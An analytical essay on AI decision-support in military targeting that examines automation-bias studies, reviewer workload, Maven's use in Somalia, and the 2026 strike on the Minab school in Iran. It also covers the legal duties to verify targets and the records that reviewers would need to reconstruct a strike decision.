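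Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments for *Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when the expected harm to civilians was high. The team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that lawyers have repeated the opposite assumption until it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

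The Israeli result is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because the reported comparison is between human and machine recommendations, not between good and bad ones. For example, someone who approves 80% of an analyst's proposals and 70% of the software's is more reluctant to follow the software, but may still approve most of its errors.

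People are apparently best at resisting bad advice when they can check it themselves, as the cadets and the Australian trainees could. The likely consequences also affect their decisions. Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon an identification of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which fits the caution that Israeli personnel showed when many civilians were at risk.

Advice can also change how people weigh lives against each other. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a talking robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 of the cadets (48%) changed their answer. Robot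 and human advisers had almost the same influence. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

Answering the same question three times may have encouraged some of these changes, and the scenario involved millions of deaths. But cadets who change their view of an acceptable sacrifice twice in one sitting might also be easy to influence on proportionality, where they have no fact to check the adviser's answer against.

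Less is known about senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. The survey measured their attitudes but did not test what they would do with a wrong recommendation.

### Whether explanations help

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made people relatively more willing to follow the software, until they were as willing to follow it as human analysts. Proposals to add explanations to these systems often assume that reviewers who see more will question more. The experiments' abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the effect as less aversion and "more thoughtful evaluations". Whether the change is an improvement depends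 on how often the software is right.

A reassuring description had a similar effect on cadets at West Point, who changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Responding to evidence of testing makes officers' decisions safer only if the evidence is true and applies to the war they are fighting.

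Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A list of three suspicious phone calls beneath the score of 87 could therefore reassure an officer without making the score more reliable. The officer would learn more from a prompt to find out who was using the phone.

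Another common suggestion is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. This may help, but it offers little protection if the reviewer's first view is a guess. Holbrook's participants recorded their views first and still changed their minds more often than not.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Trained analysts could be more careful than these participants, because they often have longer than ten seconds, can ask colleagues, and know that real people will die. But the experiments may underestimate deference, because their advice was often wrong, and an officer who has approved 200 sound proposals has less reason to check the next one closely. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

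The experiments also did not test the effect of orders. Participants were free to disagree with the software, whereas Israeli officers reportedly had to treat a listing by Lavender much like an order. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an army can instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and that the fault then lies with senior officers rather than the reviewer's psychology. People who were wary of software in an experiment might still approve its proposals if their commander required it.

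An armed force could test its reviewers by slipping proposals it knows to be wrong into their work and counting how many of those they reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with images of fake weapons. Counting total rejections would not be enough, because a reviewer who rejects names at random can reject almost as many as one who judges the cases. On a list of 100 civilians and 900 fighters, a reviewer who rejects one name in ten at random removes about 100 names and leaves the civilian share at about 10%. A reviewer who judges the cases and rejects half of the civilians and 5% of the fighters removes 95 names and cuts the civilian share to 5.5%.

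### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of the war with Iran, which according to CSIS was ten times what was possible before the system existed. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, and more if the work were shared. The table shows how many people it would take to review 1,000 targets in a day.

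| Review time per target | Total work | People needed if they never stopped | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 | 250 |

A large headquarters could find 63 reviewers, or even the 250 it would need if an analyst, a second analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spent half an hour on every target. The pace of strikes does not by itself prove carelessness, but it becomes a problem if the same person has to handle every case. A commander who personally approved 1,000 strikes in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on the files.

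Forces also prepare many targets before a war, and a single airfield can supply dozens of them. If staff had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets, they might spend five minutes checking each of those for changes and 30 minutes on each of the other 200. The work would then fall to about 167 hours, which seven people could cover round the clock. Staff could not safely skip the five-minute checks, because some entries will be out of date. As a war continues and the prepared targets run out, a growing share of targets will need the full review.

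No armed force has published records of how long its reviewers take. The best-known figure comes from an Israeli officer, who reported that it took 20 seconds to check that a person listed by Lavender was male. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think that early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations in which experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the law after a system located a target. The officer's and Mimran's accounts may both be accurate, since a team could deliberate over an important building while an operator hurried through a list of junior suspects.

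If the officer's account is right, lack of time does not fully explain why the checks were so short. Checking all of the roughly 37,000 people on the reported list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. One hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts could do the longer checks in just over three weeks, provided they had independent evidence to examine.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that their concern extended beyond weapons that select their own targets. For planned strikes, a force can often make up for the lack of time by adding staff or attacking fewer targets each day. More staff would not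 help with a missile launcher that will move in four minutes, because the checks on a single target often must be done in sequence.

### What forces do with the time they save

Military users reply that software gives people more time to think. In July 2025 a US Air Force squadron in Nevada spent four days using Maven software in a simulated battle. The exercise was partly meant to speed up decisions and reduce the "cognitive load" on the people making them, according to Military Times (2025). The volume of data makes this a serious argument. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of the company's images. Without software, nobody would look at most of them, including any that showed civilians near a target.

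Drew Cukor estimated that his team spent 97% of its time gathering data. For an analyst who covers one target in a ten-hour day, that would leave 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to 42 minutes, the analyst could finish the target in an hour, then use the other nine hours to examine it more closely or to handle nine more targets with 18 minutes of analysis each.

The tenfold increase CSIS reports suggests that US forces used much of the saving to strike more targets. An official at the Pentagon's mapping agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had since made targeting another five times faster. Neither figure measures how much time analysts now spend on each case, which the military would need to show to support its defence. Software can free people for hard cases only if commanders let them spend the time there. Somebody must also recognise which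 cases are hard, and a wrong record with a high score may look like an easy case.

Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets is a more serious danger than automation bias. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than they legally could because they were unable to find or strike them all. In his illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. Even if reviewers caught every mistake, a force with the AI system could lawfully cause far more destruction. As one remedy, he and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored a presumption that a strike proposed with such software is unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He concedes that strict limits could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

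### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars' counts of alleged US strikes in Somalia allow a rough comparison of real operations in the two years before and the two years after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The arrival date comes from Manson's book on the project. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures used to derive the last row of the table.

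| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike for about 19. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference of that size at least a fifth of the time.

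The US government also changed its rules shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the requirement to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot compare strikes with and without it.

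The counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on local reports that Airwars grades as fair or that US forces have confirmed. The low estimate of 91 is below the 104 deaths in the two periods of the comparison, so the comparison probably used a broader count.

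Palantir told the researchers that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures from Somalia. According to Manson, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers first trained them on drone footage from there.

Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second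 review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal mistake was a human judgement about who was in it.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

People also make such mistakes without targeting software. The American team that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul had followed his car for eight hours. Three days before the strike, on 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, the kind of car Ahmadi drove.

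General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after the *New York Times* had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs). Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought viewers could easily have missed the child.

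Public accounts do not attribute the misidentification to AI, so the strike is a reminder that people can also judge badly without a machine's advice. It also shows that more time for review does not guarantee better judgement. The team had many times the 30 minutes allowed in the calculation for Iran, but spent that time adding to a theory that nobody was responsible for challenging.

Software might have prevented the strike if it had searched aid organisations' records and connected the car with Ahmadi's employer. It might also have turned the same suspicious stops into a high score and made the team more certain. Neither this one case nor the Somali figures can show which is more likely. To find out, an armed force would have to give comparable cases to analysts with and without the software, and investigate who the people in those cases really were.

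Said recommended that a separate team challenge the assumptions behind such strikes before anyone fires. This would also help the officer with the score of 87, as long as the second team had other evidence and the authority to stop the attack.

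## The strike on the school in Minab

A second team can stop a mistaken attack only if it has evidence that the first team lacked. An American analyst reportedly recorded such evidence about a building in Minab, a town in southern Iran, more than six years before US missiles hit it. The building was by then a primary school, but the analyst's note never reached the people who chose the target.

### The attack

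On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. The most detailed public findings come from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts that reports to the Human Rights Council. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second killed many of the children who had gone upstairs by then.

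The mission found that at least 156 people died, most of them children. Airwars has identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Early press reports, such as one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave at least 175.

The mission also concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from the base. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a school. He and the mission could both be right if the people who aimed the missiles thought the building belonged to the navy. If so, the mistake was in the choice of building, and the missiles' accuracy could not protect the children.

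### A naval building that became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the naval base. PolitiFact reported that by 2016 a new wall separated it from the base. Newser lists other public signs of the change, including a separate entrance, playground markings visible from 2017, dozens of online photos of the pupils and an entry in Iranian business listings. Gizmodo reported that colourful murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

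American records still described the site as a naval facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, had labelled the building a target and passed that label to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the DIA had concentrated more on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than on Iran's navy, which became a priority only with the war.

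The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. It also cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, which had no link to the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note.

The age of the imagery alone does not explain the mistake. A picture from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall and the playground markings appeared. Anyone who compared it with a picture from 2013 could have seen that part of the base had been cut off. But Semafor points out that reviewers who had outdated information and did not make that comparison had little reason to doubt the label. Reviewers could therefore repeat the old conclusion each time without testing it.

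Accounts of the analyst's note differ. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the analyst noticed "changes", which should have prompted somebody to look again. In an Associated Press (AP) video on Dailymotion, a US official says that an analyst identified the building as a school, but that this information did not spread across the intelligence agencies and the military. If that is right, somebody only had to move the information from one system to another, without anyone looking again.

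The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. An analyst's careful work could therefore have no effect on the target list.

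### The last chances to catch the mistake

Semafor's sources thought the Minab compound was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

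American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it ordered formal vetting. The reviewers also had more targets than usual to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays reports that planners had added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.

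CNN's three sources described repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence. Senior officers reportedly bypassed these warnings for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the sources said that ignoring the alerts contributed directly to the strike.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
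|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Video, weapons analysis, the UN mission and an initial US assessment | Established, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility |
| The building was once part of the base and was separate by 2016 | Satellite images | Established |
| An analyst recorded the change years before the strike | Unnamed officials who spoke to reporters | Probable, but nobody has published the note |
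| Senior officers ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Reported, without public documents |
| Maven put the school forward as a target | Conflicting press accounts | Unknown |
| Analysts formally vetted the target before the strike | Only what is normal practice | Unknown |
| The approving officer could see how old the record was | No public evidence | Unknown |

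### An inquiry without a published result

A preliminary American assessment found within two weeks that US forces were probably responsible. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* reported that the assessment described the strike as unintentional, and that Israel was not operating in the area at the time. A formal inquiry followed under Army Regulation 15-6. Lawfare describes this kind of inquiry as one that a commander orders to establish the facts and recommend further action. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command.

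The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says the general's findings reached Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay since then to layers of mistakes going back years. Meanwhile, Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so only a few officers could read them. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the lessons.

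The DIA almost always carries out a full review after such a strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one. One source said a review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombing had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

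In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On 6 December, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported that a lawsuit had been filed over the strike. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and Iran's government has an interest in the case.

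### Old records, Maven and missing staff

In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources agreed, and Semafor argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake because even an internet search could have revealed the school. The evidence for human error is strong. The wrong label was probably older than the current version of Maven, and the pupils' photographs were publicly available online.

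Other accounts give software a larger role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. This is compatible with Semafor's account of a list going back decades if Maven drew on the old database to compile a new list. The software would then have copied the mistake rather than created it, and perhaps given the school a high priority.

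Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. The headline is stronger than the findings he describes, which list over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. A French summary of the same findings, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

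Staff may have relied on Maven to flag outdated entries and stopped checking for themselves. CNN's sources, however, say that Maven gave warnings and commanders ignored them. Both accounts could be true. If commanders waived alerts on hundreds of entries at once, people further down the line might have assumed that somebody had checked the school because nobody had objected to it specifically. But the two problems need different remedies: training or better software for staff who expect too much of it, and somebody with the authority to stop commanders who dismiss its warnings.

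Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The DIA, not Palantir, oversees the database with the wrong label, so the company's defence is reasonable as far as the data is concerned. But software can work as designed and still encourage its users to check less. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection.

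A third explanation is that the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have found the school. According to TribLive, the cuts affected both Central Command and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which a 2022 law had established to help reduce civilian deaths. A former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality over legality. The label had already been wrong for years before the cuts, so they cannot explain the original error. They may explain why nobody caught it in the last weeks before the war if the missing staff would have reviewed this building, but no public account establishes that they would have.

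Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the American strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, which officials also described as tragic, to support her view that the Pentagon was failing before it adopted AI tools. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements.

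That argument is most convincing on the number of attacks. Klare gives a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Suppose one in 1,000 entries on a target list described a former military building that civilians now used. A force that struck 13,000 targets from that list would hit about 13 of these buildings, while a force that had time to strike only 1,300 would hit one or two. Software that allowed the larger number of attacks could therefore cause most of these strikes even if it made no mistakes itself.

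### The UN mission's legal finding

In September the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It described the school as a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. The finding is not legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

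In law, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so even a missile aimed at one building can qualify. The United States could reply that its officers believed they were attacking a naval building, but the mission's answer depends on the duty to verify. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission held that failing to update the database and to confirm that the building was a military objective was more than negligence. It concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

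The difference between negligence and recklessness matters because a careless mistake is not normally a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) had written in March of possible "gross negligence". In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but ruled out mere negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court.

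The mission's reasoning is strong on verification but weaker on awareness, which it attributes to "the US" even though the knowledge was apparently spread among people who did not pass it on to one another. The analyst who knew that the building had changed did not choose targets, and the people who did may not have known about this building. A state can be responsible for the combined actions of its officials, but a prosecutor would need to show that a particular person knew of the risk and went ahead.

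If CNN's sources are right, the officers who ignored the alerts are the best candidates for a finding of recklessness. They could argue that old intelligence did not make any one target particularly risky. Suppose they waived the alerts on 1,000 entries, and one in 500 was now civilian. The risk for any single building would be 0.2%, which hardly seems substantial, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian building across all 1,000 would be about 86%. The law judges each attack separately, so on these figures a court could clear the officers of recklessness over the school even though their decision made a strike on some civilian building very likely. The case against them would be much stronger if an alert had concerned the school itself.

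The duty to verify avoids part of this difficulty, because a breach does not require proof of what anyone knew. Völkerrechtsblog follows Wolf in applying the duty to the whole targeting process. It concludes that, if Central Command used Maven for this strike, verification fell short when staff or software classified the building. The classification was probably correct at first, and the mistake was to treat it as permanent.

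### The step at which judgement was missing

The approving officer may have made a sensible decision on the information shown. If the screen showed a naval building on a naval base, on a list that lawyers and analysts had already reviewed, many competent officers would have approved the attack. Even an officer who understood every part of the software could have done so, because the missing fact was in a tool that had no connection to the target database. An explanation of how Maven ranked its targets would not have revealed that fact. More time would not have helped much either, unless somebody had used it to look beyond the official record.

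This defence has limits, because an experienced officer should know that buildings change hands and that old target lists contain mistakes. If the screen showed the date of the last check, or an alert that a new check was needed, the officer had a reason to ask before approving. If it showed neither, the officer was in much the same position as the people who approved the Belgrade strike without knowing that the location was an estimate.

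The analyst who flagged the changes in 2019 looked at the place and questioned an old conclusion, which is the kind of judgement the law relies on. But nobody seems to have had the task of deciding what the note meant for the target. Somebody should have had to choose between removing the building from the target database, keeping it there with a reason, and suspending it until an analyst could check. Because the tool had no link to the database, nobody faced that choice, and the old label stayed in force.

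The alerts would have created another opportunity to make the choice shortly before the war. If senior officers did ignore them, human judgement was still involved. People decided that speed was worth the risk of using old information, and they decided this for many targets at once, without examining the ones affected. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a "moribund" career field that had withered over two decades and become hard to staff by 2017, which suggests that the people best able to question an old entry were already scarce.

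### The changes at Central Command

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has added more open-source information and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

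These measures address some of what went wrong. A program that searched business listings and compared images from different years could well have found the school. It would also be used to find reasons not to attack, and unexplained results do less harm when software is used that way. The new refresh procedures should make it harder to attack a site based on a label that nobody has checked for years.

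But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so someone still has to enter corrections there. If Maven flags a school and an analyst takes the building off one target list, the old label stays in the database and may reappear when someone else draws up another list. The 2019 note failed for much the same reason.

The number of alerts could also be a problem. Suppose a database has 10,000 entries, 20 of which describe buildings that have passed to civilian use. New software flags 18 of these, along with 5% of the other 9,980 entries. Staff would receive 517 alerts, of which about one in 29 would be correct. At 30 minutes each, checking them all would take about 259 hours, or one day for a team of 33. That is a modest amount of work before a war, but if the first 50 alerts reveal only one or two real errors, a commander in a hurry may be tempted to waive the rest, which would return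 the other 16 or 17 flagged civilian buildings to the target list.

Staff may also stop examining entries the software has not flagged. In the same example, two civilian buildings remain among the 9,483 unflagged entries, and reviewers who trust the software will have little reason to look for them. Central Command would then depend on Maven in the way investigators reportedly criticised after Minab. It could reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of the unflagged entries.

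The reported changes therefore help most at the step where reviewers failed to notice a school. They help less when a correction never reaches the main database, and more alerts will not help if commanders can ignore them. To prevent that, Central Command would need a rule that no strike may go ahead until a named analyst has dealt with every alert about the target, and an officer outside the chain of command who can enforce the rule when the commander wants to move faster.

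## What must be recorded and disclosed for a decision to be reviewed

To enforce a rule about unresolved alerts, an officer outside the chain of command would need access to every alert and a record of who dealt with it. Other reviewers also depend on records, from the person who approves the attack to a judge who examines it ten years later. The law gives several of them duties they cannot carry out without records, but it rarely says which records they may see.

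### The approving officer and the legal adviser

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target. The officer can hardly do that without being able to open the reports behind the score, see their dates, find out whether any share a source, and look at any evidence that the man is a civilian. The ICRC recommends that the screen also let users challenge an output, without showing them so much that they can no longer engage with it. Developers should record the limits of their tests, such as having tested the software only in simulations, and give that record to users. An officer who knew that nobody had tested the software in this war would have good reason to treat the score of 87 only as a lead.

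Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on applying the law. It gives advisers no veto and no right to documents, so the commander has to order staff to produce what they need. An adviser should know who set the threshold, how many of the people who scored above it in tests were civilians, and whom the developers counted as militants when they trained the software. Nobody can work that out in the half hour before a strike, so an adviser could examine the system once beforehand, write down the conditions under which its output can support an attack, and check each file against them.

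Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills on military AI that US senators introduced in May and June 2026. Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to assess whether AI outputs comply with American and international law. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a further human review. None of the bills specifies how much time or information an operator needs to assess outputs properly.

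### Whether the software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States, which is not bound by the Protocol, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

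A government can argue that a program that ranks names needs no more review than a map or a radio, because the program itself injures nobody. The ICRC answers that Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, which include the ways in which forces use their weapons. In its view, states must review decision support systems that form part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which they expect to use one. It asks states only to consider reviewing other systems involved in decisions to use force, at least as good practice, so it does not claim that the treaty plainly covers every such program.

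Maven probably belongs in the ICRC's stricter category, because a user can select a target, assign a weapon and order the strike in one interface. A database that scores residents and sends lists to another office is harder to classify, although it may have more influence on who dies. It would be better to judge programs by their effect than by their design, and to review any program whose output can change whom or what a force attacks, or how much civilian harm the force expects.

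The House of Representatives' version of the annual US defence bill comes close to this. It would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says the demand for such rules arose because planners in the war with Iran asked software to choose the means of attack as well as lay out the steps of a strike.

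A reviewer would rarely find such software unlawful in all circumstances, since a force could always use it only to generate leads. The review is useful mainly for the conditions it sets, such as the population, the threshold and the checks that must follow. The ICRC wants states to update the review whenever they use a system in a new way or modify it so that its function or effects change. Lowering a threshold can add many civilians to a list even if the code stays the same, so it should count as a change in effects. Lawyers cannot repeat a full review every few weeks, but they could approve a range of thresholds in advance and require a new review for anything outside it.

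The reviewer also needs test results for each set of conditions. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30% in snow. An average over all weather would have hidden that drop. Tests should also cover what the software must not target. According to another article in Just Security, targeting models should recognise protected emblems such as the red cross, and would also have to cope with the many logos of aid organisations.

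### One strike file

Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI, and Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. But according to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on which information someone would need to reconstruct a decision. The table lists a suggested minimum, with invented entries for the man with the score of 87, whom the force killed at home.

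| Entry | In this file | What a reviewer can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each source and its date | Phone records from the past month, an informant's report 14 months old, and an ally's report that repeats the informant | Whether the evidence was current, and how many reports were independent |
| System version and threshold | Version 4.2, threshold of 85, lowered from 90 two days before the strike | Whether the test results applied |
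| Tested error rate for this population | 12% civilians among people who scored 90 or more | How far anyone could trust the listing |
| Contrary evidence | A clinic's payroll lists the man as a driver | Whether there was a reason to doubt |
| What the screen showed | Name, score and "3 reports", with no dates and no payroll | What the officer could have known |
| Time spent | Three minutes, in which the officer opened only the phone records | What the officer checked |
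| Who approved, and why | A major, who wrote "high score, three reports" | Who made the judgement, and on what grounds |

With the complete file, an investigator can see that the major counted three reports, though they came from only two independent sources, one of them old, and that the force had never tested the software on people like this man. Suppose 1,000 people scored 90 or more, 120 of them civilians, and the lower threshold added 500 people, 200 of them civilians. The man was in the second group, so the relevant error rate was 40%. If the file omitted the threshold, a reviewer would apply the first group's 12% error rate and think the listing far more reliable than it was.

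The wrong person may be blamed if the file does not record what the screen showed. A reviewer who found the clinic's payroll in the database might conclude that the major had ignored it, when the software had never displayed it. The major's career might end, and other officers would go on approving attacks without seeing payrolls.

Missing contrary evidence is the hardest gap to notice, because the file looks the same as one on a man about whom there was no doubt. Staff should therefore have to record which sources they searched for signs of civilian status, even when they found nothing. The list of documents the major opened is more informative than the recorded review time, because three minutes might be enough for an officer who had studied the same man the day before.

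The major also has to write down the reason before the strike, since anyone can find a good reason afterwards. Officers in a hurry will paste in stock phrases, but finding the same sentence in 400 files would be evidence that nobody was judging individual cases.

Keeping such files would not be a great burden. At 100 megabytes each, the files for 13,000 targets would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Software can log most of the entries automatically. If writing the reason for each target took two minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, shared among everyone who approves them.

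### What an explanation tool can add

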